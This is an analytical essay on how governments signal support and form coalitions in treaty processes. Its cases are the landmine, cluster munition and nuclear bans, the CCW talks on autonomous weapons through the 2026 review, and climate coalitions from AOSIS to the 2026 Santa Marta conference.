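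On the final morning nobody knew how many states would endorse the text. Delegates from NATO countries were still telephoning their capitals, and three British ministries were consulting each other. Then Canada announced its support, followed by Italy, Lebanon, Finland and Britain. Of the 49 states, 46 endorsed the text. Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Treaty Effort Moving Ahead* lists Egypt, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Britain among those whose support surprised people in the room. Japan, Poland and Romania declined, saying they preferred to work through the CCW.

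These governments can't have learned much about cluster munitions that morning. Borrie thinks they wanted other governments alongside them, and that Norway had planned for this. Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had wanted Britain to attend because that would make it harder to call the conference anti-NATO. In January, Britain agreed to attend in a letter that underlined its opposition to a "parallel track" outside the CCW. The conference was clearly the start of such a track, but Britain could hope to influence it by taking part.

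### How endorsing a text worked as a filter

The organisers of the landmine and cluster munition bans required states to accept the aim of the negotiations before taking part, to keep out those that would only block the talks. States did this for landmines through the Brussels Declaration, and for cluster munitions through a declaration produced by the Wellington Conference on Cluster Munitions in February 2008. The Wellington declaration forwarded a draft treaty to a final conference in Dublin and affirmed the goal of completing the negotiations there in May. In a speech published by the New Zealand news site Scoop, a speaker at the Wellington conference called the declaration "the ticket" to the Dublin negotiations.

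According to the rules in the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Final Document* (2008), Ireland invited every state that had subscribed to the Wellington Declaration as a participant, and other states could attend only as observers. Human Rights Watch's *82 countries endorse strong ban cluster munitions* (2008) reports that more than 100 states came to Wellington and 82 endorsed the declaration by the end of the week. Dublin had 107 participants, so at least 25 more states must have subscribed in the meantime.

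Requiring states to sign the Wellington declaration before they could vote in the Dublin negotiations kept out those that wanted no treaty, but not those that wanted a weak one. In the five-state example, a small burden on supporters makes the list more accurate because it deters insincere ones. A vote is instead a reward for signing, and it is worth at least as much to a government that hopes to weaken the text. In a press release published by Scoop (2008) during the Wellington conference, campaigners accused Britain, France, Germany and Japan of trying to exempt certain weapons, allow a transition period and protect joint operations with countries outside the treaty. All four signed a few days later. Signing was easier for them because, under the declaration, a compendium of rival proposals also went to the Dublin negotiations, so they didn't have to give up their amendments.

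The organisers seem to have accepted this risk because they expected the balance to shift. At first most participants were Western industrialised states, many of which assumed they would keep their newer weapons. During 2007 the process attracted many developing countries that cared more about harm to civilians than about military use. Borrie describes how the burden of proof moved onto states that wanted exemptions, much as Price does for landmines. Part of this change came from new states joining rather than from earlier participants changing their minds.

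Britain had wanted to keep a rocket fired from helicopters and a type of bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism. Gordon Brown's government gave up both on 28 May 2008, during the Dublin conference, and the conference agreed on the text the same day. This looks like persuasion if the test is whether a state drops a condition that the draft still doesn't meet. But retired generals and the press had been putting pressure on Brown at home, and Britain did get a clause that allows joint operations with states outside the treaty.

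### Nuclear weapons

The nuclear ban treaty grew out of a series of joint statements about what nuclear weapons do to people. In May 2012 Switzerland read one on behalf of 16 states at a meeting on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which five states keep nuclear weapons and promise to negotiate disarmament. This mainly announced states that already worked together. Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, for example, had belonged to the same disarmament group since the late 1990s. Later versions were open to any state that wanted to add its name:

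| Date | What states supported | Number in favour |
|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | Statement on humanitarian impact | 16 |
| October 2012 | Statement on humanitarian impact | 35 |
| April 2013 | Statement without the call to "outlaw" nuclear weapons | 80 |
| October 2013 | Statement that also mentioned "all approaches" to disarmament | 125 |
| October 2014 | Similar statement | 155 |
| April 2015 | Similar statement | 159 |
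| December 2015 | UN resolution containing the Humanitarian Pledge | 139 |
| October 2016 | Negotiating mandate, vote in committee | 123 |
| December 2016 | Negotiating mandate, final vote | 113 |
| July 2017 | Adoption of the treaty | 122 |

The list of states grew as the wording became easier to accept. Both 2012 statements urged states to intensify their efforts to "outlaw" nuclear weapons, but the April 2013 statement did not. Japan, which relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence, still refused to join because the text said that nobody should use nuclear weapons again "under any circumstances". It joined that October, after New Zealand had made the text more open to other approaches to disarmament. At the same session, Australia read a rival statement for 17 states, including Japan, arguing that a ban alone would not eliminate nuclear weapons. Joining both statements reveals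 very little about whether a government would support a treaty.

Norway, Mexico and Austria each held a conference on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons between March 2013 and December 2014. At the end of the last one, Austria pledged in its own name to work to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons", and then invited other states to join. By the end of the NPT review conference in May 2015, 107 states had done so, and the text became known as the Humanitarian Pledge. No NATO member endorsed it. In this case, the public pledge came before the coalition that formed around it, although Austria had worked privately with many of the states for years.

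A UN working group discussed a nuclear weapons ban in 2016. Its members had hoped to adopt their report by consensus, but Australia called for a vote in August. The group adopted the report, which recommended treaty negotiations, by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa then led a resolution to mandate the negotiations. Before the vote in October, the United States urged its NATO allies to vote no rather than abstain. The resolution passed the General Assembly's First Committee by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions.

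The nuclear ban negotiations were open to every UN member, so no state had to endorse a text to take part. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all of their allies chose not to attend. The Netherlands attended, partly because its parliament wanted it to, and cast the only vote against the treaty. Singapore abstained.

### Which supporters dropped away

Of the 16 states behind the first nuclear statement, 12 voted for the mandate in October 2016. Denmark and Norway voted against it, Switzerland abstained, and the Holy See had no vote. Japan voted against it too. Denmark, Norway and Japan could deplore the effects of nuclear weapons without offending the United States, but they couldn't vote to ban the weapons that it had promised to use in their defence. Norway had also changed governments in October 2013, a few months after hosting the first conference. Switzerland voted to adopt the finished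 treaty in 2017 but never signed it, so its abstention was a better guide to where it would end up than its later yes. (Vote totals also depend on attendance. The December vote took place two days before Christmas.)

In December 1996, 157 states voted for the General Assembly's appeal to pursue a ban on landmines. Six months later, 97 signed the Brussels Declaration, which committed them to a particular draft and a date. The number then rose to 121 when the treaty was signed. Support for the cluster munition ban also grew as the text became more specific, from 25 states to 46 to 82, because the organisers kept inviting more states. A growing total can hide states that dropped out, which can be identified only by comparing the lists of names.

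Eight of the 46 states that endorsed the Oslo Declaration are missing from the Wellington list: Afghanistan, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Colombia, Egypt, Jordan, Latvia, Liechtenstein and Serbia. A state may be missing just because its ministry was small and busy. Bosnia and Serbia still took part in the Dublin negotiations, and Afghanistan, Colombia and Liechtenstein signed the treaty in December 2008. In all, 39 of the 46 signed that month, all but Argentina, Egypt, Finland, Jordan, Latvia, Serbia and Slovakia.

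Early supporters were somewhat more reliable. Of the 25 states behind the November 2006 declaration, 23 signed the treaty in December 2008, compared with 16 of the 21 others that endorsed the Oslo text in February 2007. The difference is only a few states, but it fits Seabra and Mesquita's view that an early signature is a better sign of priority than a late one. Six governments had surprised people by endorsing the Oslo text. Egypt and Finland didn't sign the treaty, but the other four, all large NATO members, did. A sponsor that had dismissed every reluctant endorser would therefore have lost some of its most valuable partners.

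## Why have years of declared support not produced an autonomous weapons treaty?

The states that banned landmines and cluster munitions gave up on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and agreed their treaties elsewhere. The CCW's members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and more than half have now said they are ready to negotiate, so the supporters know who their partners are. Yet when the latest review ended on 21 November 2026 without a treaty mandate, they agreed to continue in the same forum.

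An autonomous weapon is, roughly, one that can identify, select and attack a target without a person intervening. One example is a drone that searches an area, picks out a vehicle by itself and dives on it.

### Twelve years in a consensus forum

The CCW's members agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. The experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the members then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group is open to every member despite its name, and it decides by consensus, as the CCW itself does.

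In 2023 the members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a non-binding declaration, and the elements are parts that states could use to build either. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, calls this "a carefully crafted formula" in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a document from the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament. The wording had to be carefully crafted because it needed the support of both governments that wanted a treaty and governments determined to prevent one.

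The group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. In den Bosch gave it a rolling text, a draft that the chair revises after each round of comments, so that delegations argue about wording instead of making general speeches. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) states that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a delegation could reopen an agreed paragraph until the last evening.

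By January 2026 the draft had five parts, including a description of the weapons, a restatement of existing law and a set of obligations specific to autonomous weapons. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports a dispute over a clause that let states acquire prohibited weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair said that the clause came from the cluster munitions treaty. Critics replied that he had left out the reporting duties that the treaty attaches to it, and that the treaty bans cluster munitions outright, while the draft did not ban autonomous weapons outright.

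The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The chair stated for the record that day, in a session transcribed by the United Nations, that the report's description of the weapons covers whatever a system can do, regardless of what its makers designed it for. This avoided the kind of loophole that "primarily designed" had created for landmines. But the draft also lost content in its final week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial transcript of a preparatory meeting held a few days later, records Brazil complaining that references to reliability, predictability and traceability had disappeared, although every earlier version had contained them. Austria blamed last-minute changes by "a few delegations", which it did not name. Campaigners named the United States, Russia and their allies, according to World Radio Switzerland's *New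 global accord close to being finalised*.

Three years of detailed argument brought governments closer on some technical questions, such as what an autonomous weapon is, where the American delegate said agreement had "long eluded us". There is much less evidence that any government changed its mind about whether to have a treaty. Russia told the preparatory meeting that its position was unchanged and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Türkiye joined the consensus on the report but recalled its "consistent position" that the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument. All 128 members could accept the report because it left open whether there should be a treaty, so their acceptance is almost no guide to which of them would join one.

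### What the counts of supporters measure

As with landmines, campaigners kept lists of supporters, and by 2020 they had counted 30 states that had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. One of them, China, wanted to ban using the weapons but not developing them.

Later counts of supporting states mostly come from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, and its monitoring project, Automated Decision Research. The project's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) explains how the best documented count grew. In September 2025 Brazil read the expert group a joint statement in which 42 states called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations and said they were ready to begin them "within the CCW". In November 44 states submitted the same position as a working paper to the annual meeting of CCW members. The two lists together contain 46 different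 states. The annual meeting offered little opportunity to win over others because it skipped the general debate and lasted 31 minutes, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* noted.

In March 2026, 41 states expressed support for negotiating on the basis of the text, 26 of them for the first time. Four more did so in September by joining an updated version of Brazil's statement, which by then had 47 signatories. This brought the total to 76 states, 70 of which belong to the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) had given the total in August as over 70, including 66 CCW members.

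Many more states backed resolutions in the General Assembly. In November 2025, 156 states voted in committee for a draft resolution on autonomous weapons that called on the CCW's members to work towards completing the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). A year later, the committee's next resolution on the subject got 163 votes (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Halfway through the November 2026 review, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news service Jurist describes the 98 slightly more loosely, as states "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument.

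| Date | States | What they supported | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 30 | A ban on fully autonomous weapons | Campaigners |
| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiations in the CCW based on the rolling text | The signatories |
| November 2025 | 156 | A resolution on completing the elements | UN vote |
| August 2026 | Over 70 | Negotiations based on the rolling text | Stop Killer Robots |
| September 2026 | 76 | Negotiations based on the rolling text | Automated Decision Research |
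| September 2026 | 130 | A legally binding instrument, at any time since monitoring began | Automated Decision Research |
| Autumn 2026 | 163 | The next General Assembly resolution | UN vote |
| November 2026 | 98 | A legally binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one | Stop Killer Robots |

Support did not halve, double and then fall by two fifths within about a year, as it would appear to have done if 156, 76, 163 and 98 were read as one series. A government could vote for the resolution because it wanted a treaty, wanted voluntary guidelines, or was content for talks in the CCW to continue. The vote was also open to all 193 UN members, while the CCW has only 128.

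The gap between 130 and 98 doesn't show that 32 states changed their minds either. The 130 states outnumber the CCW's members, so some of them must be outside it. The list is also cumulative, so a government that declared support once under a previous president may still be on it. The 76 aren't simply the strongest supporters among the 130, since some of them have endorsed negotiations on the text without ever explicitly endorsing a binding instrument.

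The number of supporting states can also jump without many governments deciding separately. The states that declared support in March 2026 included those covered by a statement from the African Group, which speaks for the CCW's African members. Some of those governments may have pressed for the statement, while others may have given it little thought.

The campaigners want a treaty and benefit from a high count, but they publish the names behind their list of 76, so governments can correct it. They also report a less favorable figure: of the 26 countries that spoke most often in the March session, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not, and 5 had not stated a position. Russia spoke the most. Under the consensus rule, the eight that did not support an instrument matter more than any number of supporters who rarely speak.

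### The November 2026 review

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November under a Swiss president, Julien Thöni, and a Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer Salcedo, led the work on autonomous weapons. WOZ's *Killerroboter* (2026), a report in a Swiss weekly, describes a reception that evening at which Reto Wollenmann of the Swiss foreign ministry showed a Peruvian colleague a paragraph he had just written on his phone. The paragraph proposed to prepare the way for negotiations and let states decide later whether the result would be legally or only politically binding. The Peruvian nodded, and Wollenmann went to try it on the Americans and the Russians.

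Russia wanted to change the conference's rules of procedure to stop observers such as the European Union from speaking, so from Tuesday the delegations discussed autonomous weapons in informal sessions closed to the public. Governments may have spoken more frankly there, but outsiders could no longer see who was objecting to what.

Jurist names seven states that led the push for a binding protocol: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. All except Brazil and Panama had regularly attended the Geneva lunches where the cluster munitions coalition took shape twenty years earlier. The group hardly needed public statements to find its core members, and it knew from experience how to take negotiations outside the CCW.

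The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers the weapons. They were the most prominent opponents but probably not the only ones. In September, India had asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technologies, and Türkiye had ruled out a binding instrument. With two large powers objecting, smaller opponents could be vague about their positions. Ebo and Prizeman say a consensus rule provides this kind of cover.

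Delegates reached agreement in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. They gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding until the drafting is over. Thöni told the news agency AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The agreement kept Wollenmann's idea of deciding the legal form later but dropped his reference to negotiations. The group will still work by consensus.

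The Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward and argued that progress was still possible despite geopolitical tensions (Corriere del Ticino, *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»*, 2026). It acknowledged that most states had wanted a mandate for a binding instrument, that the consensus rule had prevented one, and that the main work was still to come. The ICRC (2026) regretted that members had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

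The Swiss have a point about the drafting. For the first time, the expert group has the task of writing an agreement, which is most of what a negotiating mandate would have given it. The choice of verb may matter little in practice. In September the American delegate had already said that, "regardless of the words of a future mandate", the group would need more sessions, several years and specialised subgroups to develop an instrument. The Red Cross is more convincing on what states have committed themselves to, because Russia can help to draft the whole text over two years and then insist that it is a set of guidelines.

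### Could the supporters have gone ahead?

Supporters had at least two ways to start negotiations. One is Article 8 of the CCW, which allows any member to propose a new protocol in writing. If a majority of members agree, which Stop Killer Robots says means 65, the UN Secretary-General convenes a conference to negotiate it, and states outside the CCW can attend too. By September 2026, 70 members had declared themselves ready to negotiate, and at the preparatory meeting Panama suggested exploring this route.

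However, some of the 70 states that signed Brazil's joint statement may not have supported using Article 8. The statement referred to negotiations within the CCW and to working towards "a consensus outcome", and they may have meant exactly that. Article 8 also requires states to adopt new protocols in the same way as the original convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980, so an opponent that attended the conference might still claim a right to veto the final text.

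The other option was to leave the forum and negotiate elsewhere, as the landmine states had done. Those states needed a government to host their talks, but the General Assembly could also have voted to start negotiations on autonomous weapons, as it did for the nuclear ban. It has already held informal consultations on autonomous weapons, and its resolutions on them pass by huge margins.

### Why they have stayed

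The reason governments give most often is that they want the military powers to take part. Singapore argued in September that a treaty without the states most capable of building the weapons would "hardly be considered effective", and South Korea argued much the same. Even South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned against moving the talks elsewhere. Wollenmann told WOZ that the talks were one of the last processes on the law of war in which the United States, China and Russia still worked together. The United States had by then withdrawn from the World Health Organization and the UN Human Rights Council.

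The landmine treaty also lacked the support of the United States, Russia and China, and its supporters went ahead without them. But many of those supporters had mines of their own to give up, so the treaty had a direct effect even without the largest armies. If a handful of countries build most of the world's advanced autonomous weapons, a ban among the others would at first do little except stigmatize them. I think this is the best of the reasons offered, though it gets weaker as cheap autonomous drones spread to more countries.

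A government that praises the CCW doesn't necessarily want to keep its veto, since one that wants a strong treaty with everyone in it would also call the CCW the right place. Russia called it the best possible platform and said that discussing the subject elsewhere would be "counterproductive". Israel, Germany, Japan and Brazil also praised the forum.

Another explanation is that the supporters disagree about what the treaty should contain. The Red Cross and the campaigners want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Swissinfo's *‘We don’t want killer robots’* describes a narrower Swiss aim, an explicit ban on systems that can't comply with humanitarian law. Switzerland is also open to combining binding and non-binding parts. Norway wants prohibitions and regulations but would also include practical guidelines. France said the next mandate could be to negotiate, then offered to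 work on anything everybody could accept.

These differences are real, but they don't explain much. The states behind the Oslo Declaration disagreed at least as deeply about which cluster munitions to ban, and still committed themselves to a treaty. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty already share a text that 76 states call a good enough place to start. (The version adopted in September is weaker than the one most of them had endorsed, which may have cooled some of their enthusiasm.)

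Perhaps nobody was willing to host negotiations. Canada and Norway had both announced their conferences by the time the CCW's earlier reviews closed. AFP's and Jurist's reports on the 2026 outcome mention no similar offer, but both appeared within two days of the agreement, so one could have come later. This time Norway helped Brazil and Ireland coordinate the joint statement and told the preparatory meeting that the CCW was "uniquely well suited" to the task. That is only weak evidence of its intentions, since it also kept its options open in 2006. The General Assembly could start negotiations by a vote, so the lack of a host is more likely a result of reluctance than its cause.

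### The value of one more mandate

The remaining explanation is that each mandate has gone slightly further than the one before, which has given supporters hope and a reason to wait for the next. The members first agreed to discuss the subject, then to formulate elements of an instrument, and now to elaborate the instrument itself.

Waiting can be sensible even if the military powers are unlikely to join a treaty. Suppose a treaty that includes them is worth 10 to a supporter, and a treaty without them is worth 3. If the supporter leaves the CCW now, it gets 3. If it waits two years, it gets 10 with probability p. If the military powers still haven't joined, it can leave then, but the smaller treaty is worth only 2 because more of the weapons are already in use. Waiting is therefore worth 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p on average, which is more than 3 whenever p is above one in eight.

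When the two years are up, the supporter faces a similar choice, and it will wait again if it still puts the chance above one in eight. A government that wants no treaty can therefore avoid one without defeating the supporters, by conceding enough at each review to keep their hopes above that level. The sequence of mandates since 2013 looks much as it would if the United States or Russia had planned it this way, though nothing shows that they did.

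Supporters' willingness to wait should depend on how much harm they think delay does. If the smaller treaty would be worth 1 rather than 2 after two years, waiting is better only if p is above 22%. Stop Killer Robots says that armies are already deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine. WOZ reports that the United States used AI to select about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran, although choosing targets for people to approve isn't the same as attacking without them.

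Several supporters did try to make further delay unattractive. Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico all said before the review that another round of discussion would be pointless or unacceptable, and the Red Cross's delegate stressed that the expert group's old mandate was over. None of them told the preparatory meeting what they would do if they got less than they asked for. Norway's invitation in 2006 had given frustrated states a real alternative, but in 2026 the opponents could assume that the supporters would come back.

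This limits what partner-finding can explain. These governments know from each other's statements who else wants a treaty and roughly which text they would start from. Before negotiating outside the CCW, each would also need to know who else would do so without the United States and Russia, and none of the counts covers that. A state could publicly show its willingness by announcing that it will join talks elsewhere if there is no agreement on a binding instrument by the end of 2028, provided that, say, 50 others do the same. Panama came closest in September, when it raised Article 8 and proposed that the expert group meet for no more than five days if it received another mandate only for discussion.

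## How have coalitions in the climate talks found their members?

Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty could have left their forum but stayed. Governments that want strict rules on greenhouse gases have even less reason to leave theirs, because each country's climate depends on everyone's emissions. They negotiate under the UN's 1992 climate convention, whose members meet yearly at a Conference of the Parties, or COP. The members have never agreed on a voting rule, mainly because oil exporters opposed one, so they decide by consensus.

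Governments in the climate talks speak mostly through blocs. The largest, the G77, has more than 130 developing countries, from Saudi Arabia to Vanuatu. A bloc's statement is a compromise among its members, so a government looking for partners has to work out which members actually support it.

### The small islands

In October 1987 Maumoon Abdul Gayoom, the president of the Maldives, told the UN General Assembly that a two-metre rise in sea level would submerge almost his entire country. In November 1989 the Maldives hosted a conference of fourteen small states, which issued a joint declaration on global warming and sea level rise. A year later, at a world climate conference in Geneva, a larger group of island and low-lying coastal states founded the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS). The islands had therefore organised before negotiations on the climate convention began in February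 1991.

The speech, the declaration and the alliance came in the order that models of partner-finding predict. Those models treat a state's type as private, but here the most important part of it, exposure to sea-level rise, was clear from a map, so Gayoom can't have needed a speech to learn that Kiribati was worried. A map couldn't show which islands would defy the oil exporters in the G77, or which could spare a diplomat for years of talks. The meetings in the Maldives and Geneva were probably more useful for learning this than the speech, which Gayoom seems to have aimed mostly at the large emitters.

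The convention took effect in March 1994, but it only asked industrialised countries to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Anything stricter needed a protocol, a further treaty under the convention, and members had to receive a draft six months before the conference that would adopt it. In September 1994, just before the deadline for the first COP in Berlin, Trinidad and Tobago submitted a draft on behalf of AOSIS. It would have required industrialised countries to cut their carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below the 1990 level by 2005.

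The islands emit very little and their draft required no cuts from them, so it did not show what they would give up for a treaty. But unlike the earlier declarations, it gave other governments a number and a date to accept or reject.

### Berlin, 1995

When the Berlin conference opened on 28 March 1995, the G77 had no common position on a protocol. The group also works by consensus, and its members included both the islands and the oil exporters. Many of the larger developing countries did not object to cuts by rich countries, but feared that a protocol would eventually bind them as well.

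India's delegation broke the deadlock with a paper it wrote with help from environmental groups. The paper called on industrialised countries to accept binding reductions and ruled out new commitments for developing countries. By the usual accounts, 42 developing countries backed it at first, and the number soon passed 70. Delegates called these countries the "green group", in practice the G77 without the oil exporters.

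The European Union also wanted binding targets, so the industrialised countries that were resisting them could no longer blame the developing world. Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, chaired the conference and spent the last night going back and forth between the two sides. On 7 April the members adopted the Berlin Mandate, over the objections of some oil exporters. They declared the existing commitments inadequate and started negotiations, due to end in 1997, on numerical limits for industrialised countries only. Those negotiations produced the Kyoto Protocol, which set an average cut of about 5%, far less than the islands had proposed.

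Seventy governments found each other by reacting to India's paper. They can hardly have changed their minds about climate change in a week, but the paper met a condition that many of them had held all along, which was that other countries would make the cuts. Most of this coalition was not visible in the G77's joint statements, because its members had been speaking through a bloc that couldn't agree.

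The coalition's developing countries could support the Kyoto Protocol without having to limit their own emissions, but this exemption helped keep the United States out. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound industrialised countries without also limiting developing countries' emissions, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

### The High Ambition Coalition, 2015

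Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, put the High Ambition Coalition together in private. About a dozen ministers from rich and developing countries first met in Paris in July 2015, on the sidelines of another gathering, and kept meeting for months without a public announcement. Many of them knew each other from the Cartagena Dialogue, an informal group that had brought together governments of rich and developing countries since 2010.

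The coalition went public on 8 December, in the second week of the Paris climate conference. On the same day, the European Union announced a common position with 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, and reporters soon put the coalition's membership at more than 100. Nearly all of those members came from the two blocs, which together had 107 countries (79 plus the EU's 28 at the time). Most of those governments had never attended de Brum's meetings.

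The United States publicly joined the coalition on 9 December, and Brazil on 11 December, the day before the conference adopted the Paris Agreement. Todd Stern, the American envoy, was already in close touch with de Brum, so the Americans may have decided to join well before they announced it. Less is known about Brazil's earlier contacts. Its announcement was more surprising because it usually coordinated with China, India and South Africa, none of which joined.

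Critics said that the coalition asked very little of its members. It wanted the agreement to mention a 1.5°C limit on warming and to include a long-term goal, reviews every five years and a common system for tracking emissions. But it gave members no text to sign and did not require them to cut emissions. A Chinese negotiator dismissed it as a performance. Campaigners complained that the United States could call itself ambitious while insisting that the deal rule out liability and compensation for climate damage, and the final deal did rule them out. In June 2017, under a new president, the United States announced that it would leave the Paris Agreement.

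This episode is evidence against the strong claim that states find partners through public statements. De Brum already knew whom to invite, and private meetings determined who became partners. Going public then drew in others. Some presumably joined because they could now see that the coalition was large, which still fits an explanation based on information. But the name "high ambition" also put pressure on governments to join, since those that stayed out risked looking unambitious. As in a norm cascade, the rush of late joiners is therefore weak evidence that they were persuaded.

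### The call at Belém

At the 2023 climate conference, nearly 200 countries agreed to a "transition away from fossil fuels" in their energy systems, but set no timetable. On the eve of the November 2025 conference, which Brazil hosted in Belém, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva called for a "roadmap" to put this into practice. *COP30* (2025), by the specialist climate publication Carbon Brief, describes this as the first public call for one. But according to an observer close to the talks, Lula's officials had been sounding out the idea for months, with help from a small alliance of countries that have pledged to phase out oil and gas.

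A group of seven Latin American countries and the Environmental Integrity Group, a mixed bloc that includes Mexico, South Korea and Switzerland, joined him first. AOSIS followed with its 39 members. At a joint press conference on 18 November, ministers and envoys from 24 countries described the draft agreement's mention of roadmaps as "weak". By then 82 countries supported the call, according to Prizibisczki's *83 Countries Join Call to End Fossil Fuels at COP30*. The European Union formally joined a day later, after Italy and Poland had delayed it.

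On Friday 21 November a new draft left out the roadmap. At least 29 countries, including Colombia, Germany and Britain, wrote to the Brazilian chair that they could not support an outcome without it. The next day the conference adopted a text with no roadmap. Any one of these countries could have blocked the text, but nobody objected.

The signatories abandoned the letter's position within a day, so it may have been a bluff. In exchange, Brazil promised to write a roadmap itself, outside the negotiations. Colombia and the Netherlands had also announced a conference on the subject for the following April. The package included other things that many of the signatories wanted, such as more money for adapting to climate change.

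On the same Friday, 24 countries signed a separate text, the *Belem Declaration on the Transition Away from Fossil Fuels* (2025). They reaffirmed a "shared determination to work collectively", supported the call for a roadmap and listed measures that a transition "can consider", such as help for workers. They promised no production cuts and set no dates for the transition. They welcomed Colombia's conference, the only scheduled event in the declaration.

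### "80 for and 80 against"

Brazil's negotiators justified dropping the roadmap by telling a closed meeting that there were "80 for and 80 against". Carbon Brief's *Revealed* (2025) later published both lists, which had 85 names in favour and 84 against, with 14 countries on both.

The second list, of opponents, began with a meeting of about 50 countries. Brazil's team then added the members of blocs it believed were opposed. These included all 42 of the least-developed countries at the conference, although an adviser to their chair told Carbon Brief that the group had "never blocked" a roadmap. Tuvalu was on both lists because it belongs to that group and to AOSIS, which was in favour. Turkey's delegation said its inclusion was wrong. Cambodia was listed only as an opponent, yet it signed the Belém Declaration.

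The Arab Group, chaired by Saudi Arabia, and the Like-Minded Developing Countries, chaired by India, did resist the roadmap, but their members differed. The Guardian reported that China had indicated it would not block the roadmap and that India did not object either. India's stated concern was that countries should not all have to follow the same path. So the two largest countries on the list might have accepted some version of the text.

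A bloc's chair can also misstate what the members want. Richard Muyungi of Tanzania, who chaired the African Group, told a closed meeting that all 54 of its members agreed with the Arab Group on the roadmap. Several African governments told the Guardian that this was untrue and that they supported a phase-out. They probably preferred telling a newspaper to correcting their chair in the meeting because small developing countries depend on their bloc when they ask for money, and public quarrels weaken it.

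Supporters benefited from the same arithmetic. Most of the 85 names also came from blocs, and some of those governments may have given the roadmap no more thought than Cambodia gave to opposing it. But for a ministry with three climate officials, a bloc is often the only way to be heard on a dozen subjects at once. The islands' influence since 1990 has depended on speaking together. What a bloc gains in volume it loses in precision, and a sponsor who needs to know which members would do something has to ask them one at a time. (Statistical studies of states' positions run into the same problem.)

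A country's development status also limits what it can say. Under the 1992 convention, listed industrialised countries are expected to act first, and the richest of them are to help pay for developing countries. Developing countries have defended this division ever since, and it affects how their statements should be read. India called for binding cuts in 1995, but only for other countries, whereas a roadmap away from fossil fuels would apply to India as well. Brandon Wu of the campaign group ActionAid USA argued after Belém that many developing countries were uncomfortable with the roadmap because it came without enough money, and that the roadmap and the money belong in one package.

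On this view, a poor country that would give up coal if somebody helped to pay may have to oppose a text on coal until the money arrives. A sponsor then cannot tell it apart from a country that intends to burn coal whatever it is offered. Morrow and Cope found the same difficulty with states that say they need a long transition period.

Rich countries and oil producers could support the roadmap without conceding much either. Australia and Norway supported it while exporting large amounts of fossil fuels, and Brazil had approved new drilling near the mouth of the Amazon a few weeks before Lula's speech.

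### Who came to Santa Marta

Colombia and the Netherlands held their promised conference in Santa Marta, Colombia, from 24 to 29 April 2026. *Santa Marta* (Dunne, 2026) lists the 57 participants, counting the European Union as one. The hosts chose whom to invite and left out China, India, Russia and the United States. The Dutch climate minister, Stientje van Veldhoven, said they had based the invitations partly on "what happened in Belém" and partly on existing initiatives against fossil fuels.

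That is direct evidence of a host using public statements to choose partners, as campaigners did with landmines in 1996 and Norway did with cluster munitions ten years later. Comparing the lists shows which of the statements at Belém were the better guide:

| Position at Belém | Countries | Of these, came to Santa Marta |
|---|---|---|
| On the list of supporters, and signed the declaration | 23 | 21 |
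| On the list of supporters, did not sign | 62 | 17 |
| On the list of opponents only | 70 | 10 |

(The other nine participants, among them Canada, Italy and the EU itself, were on neither list.)

About nine in ten of the countries that had signed something in their own name attended the conference, compared with about one in four of the other supporters. Some of this gap means little, because Colombia and the Netherlands announced the conference at the event where countries signed the declaration, and signing it was close to accepting an invitation. Not every absent supporter stayed away by choice either, since some were not invited and a flight to Colombia is expensive for a small ministry. But the gap is large, and attendance also differed by bloc. Of the 37 AOSIS members on the list of supporters, 11 came, compared with 14 of the 23 supporters that belonged to neither AOSIS nor the EU.

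Six of the ten "opponents" were least-developed countries that Brazil's team had added to the list as a group, although one of them, Tanzania, probably belonged there. Turkey denied ever having opposed the roadmap. In the final hours at Belém, the other three, the Philippines, Vietnam and Nigeria, had spoken strongly against including the roadmap. Nigeria's minister was the first participant to speak in the opening plenary at Santa Marta, and he said the question was not whether extraction should decline but how to manage it.

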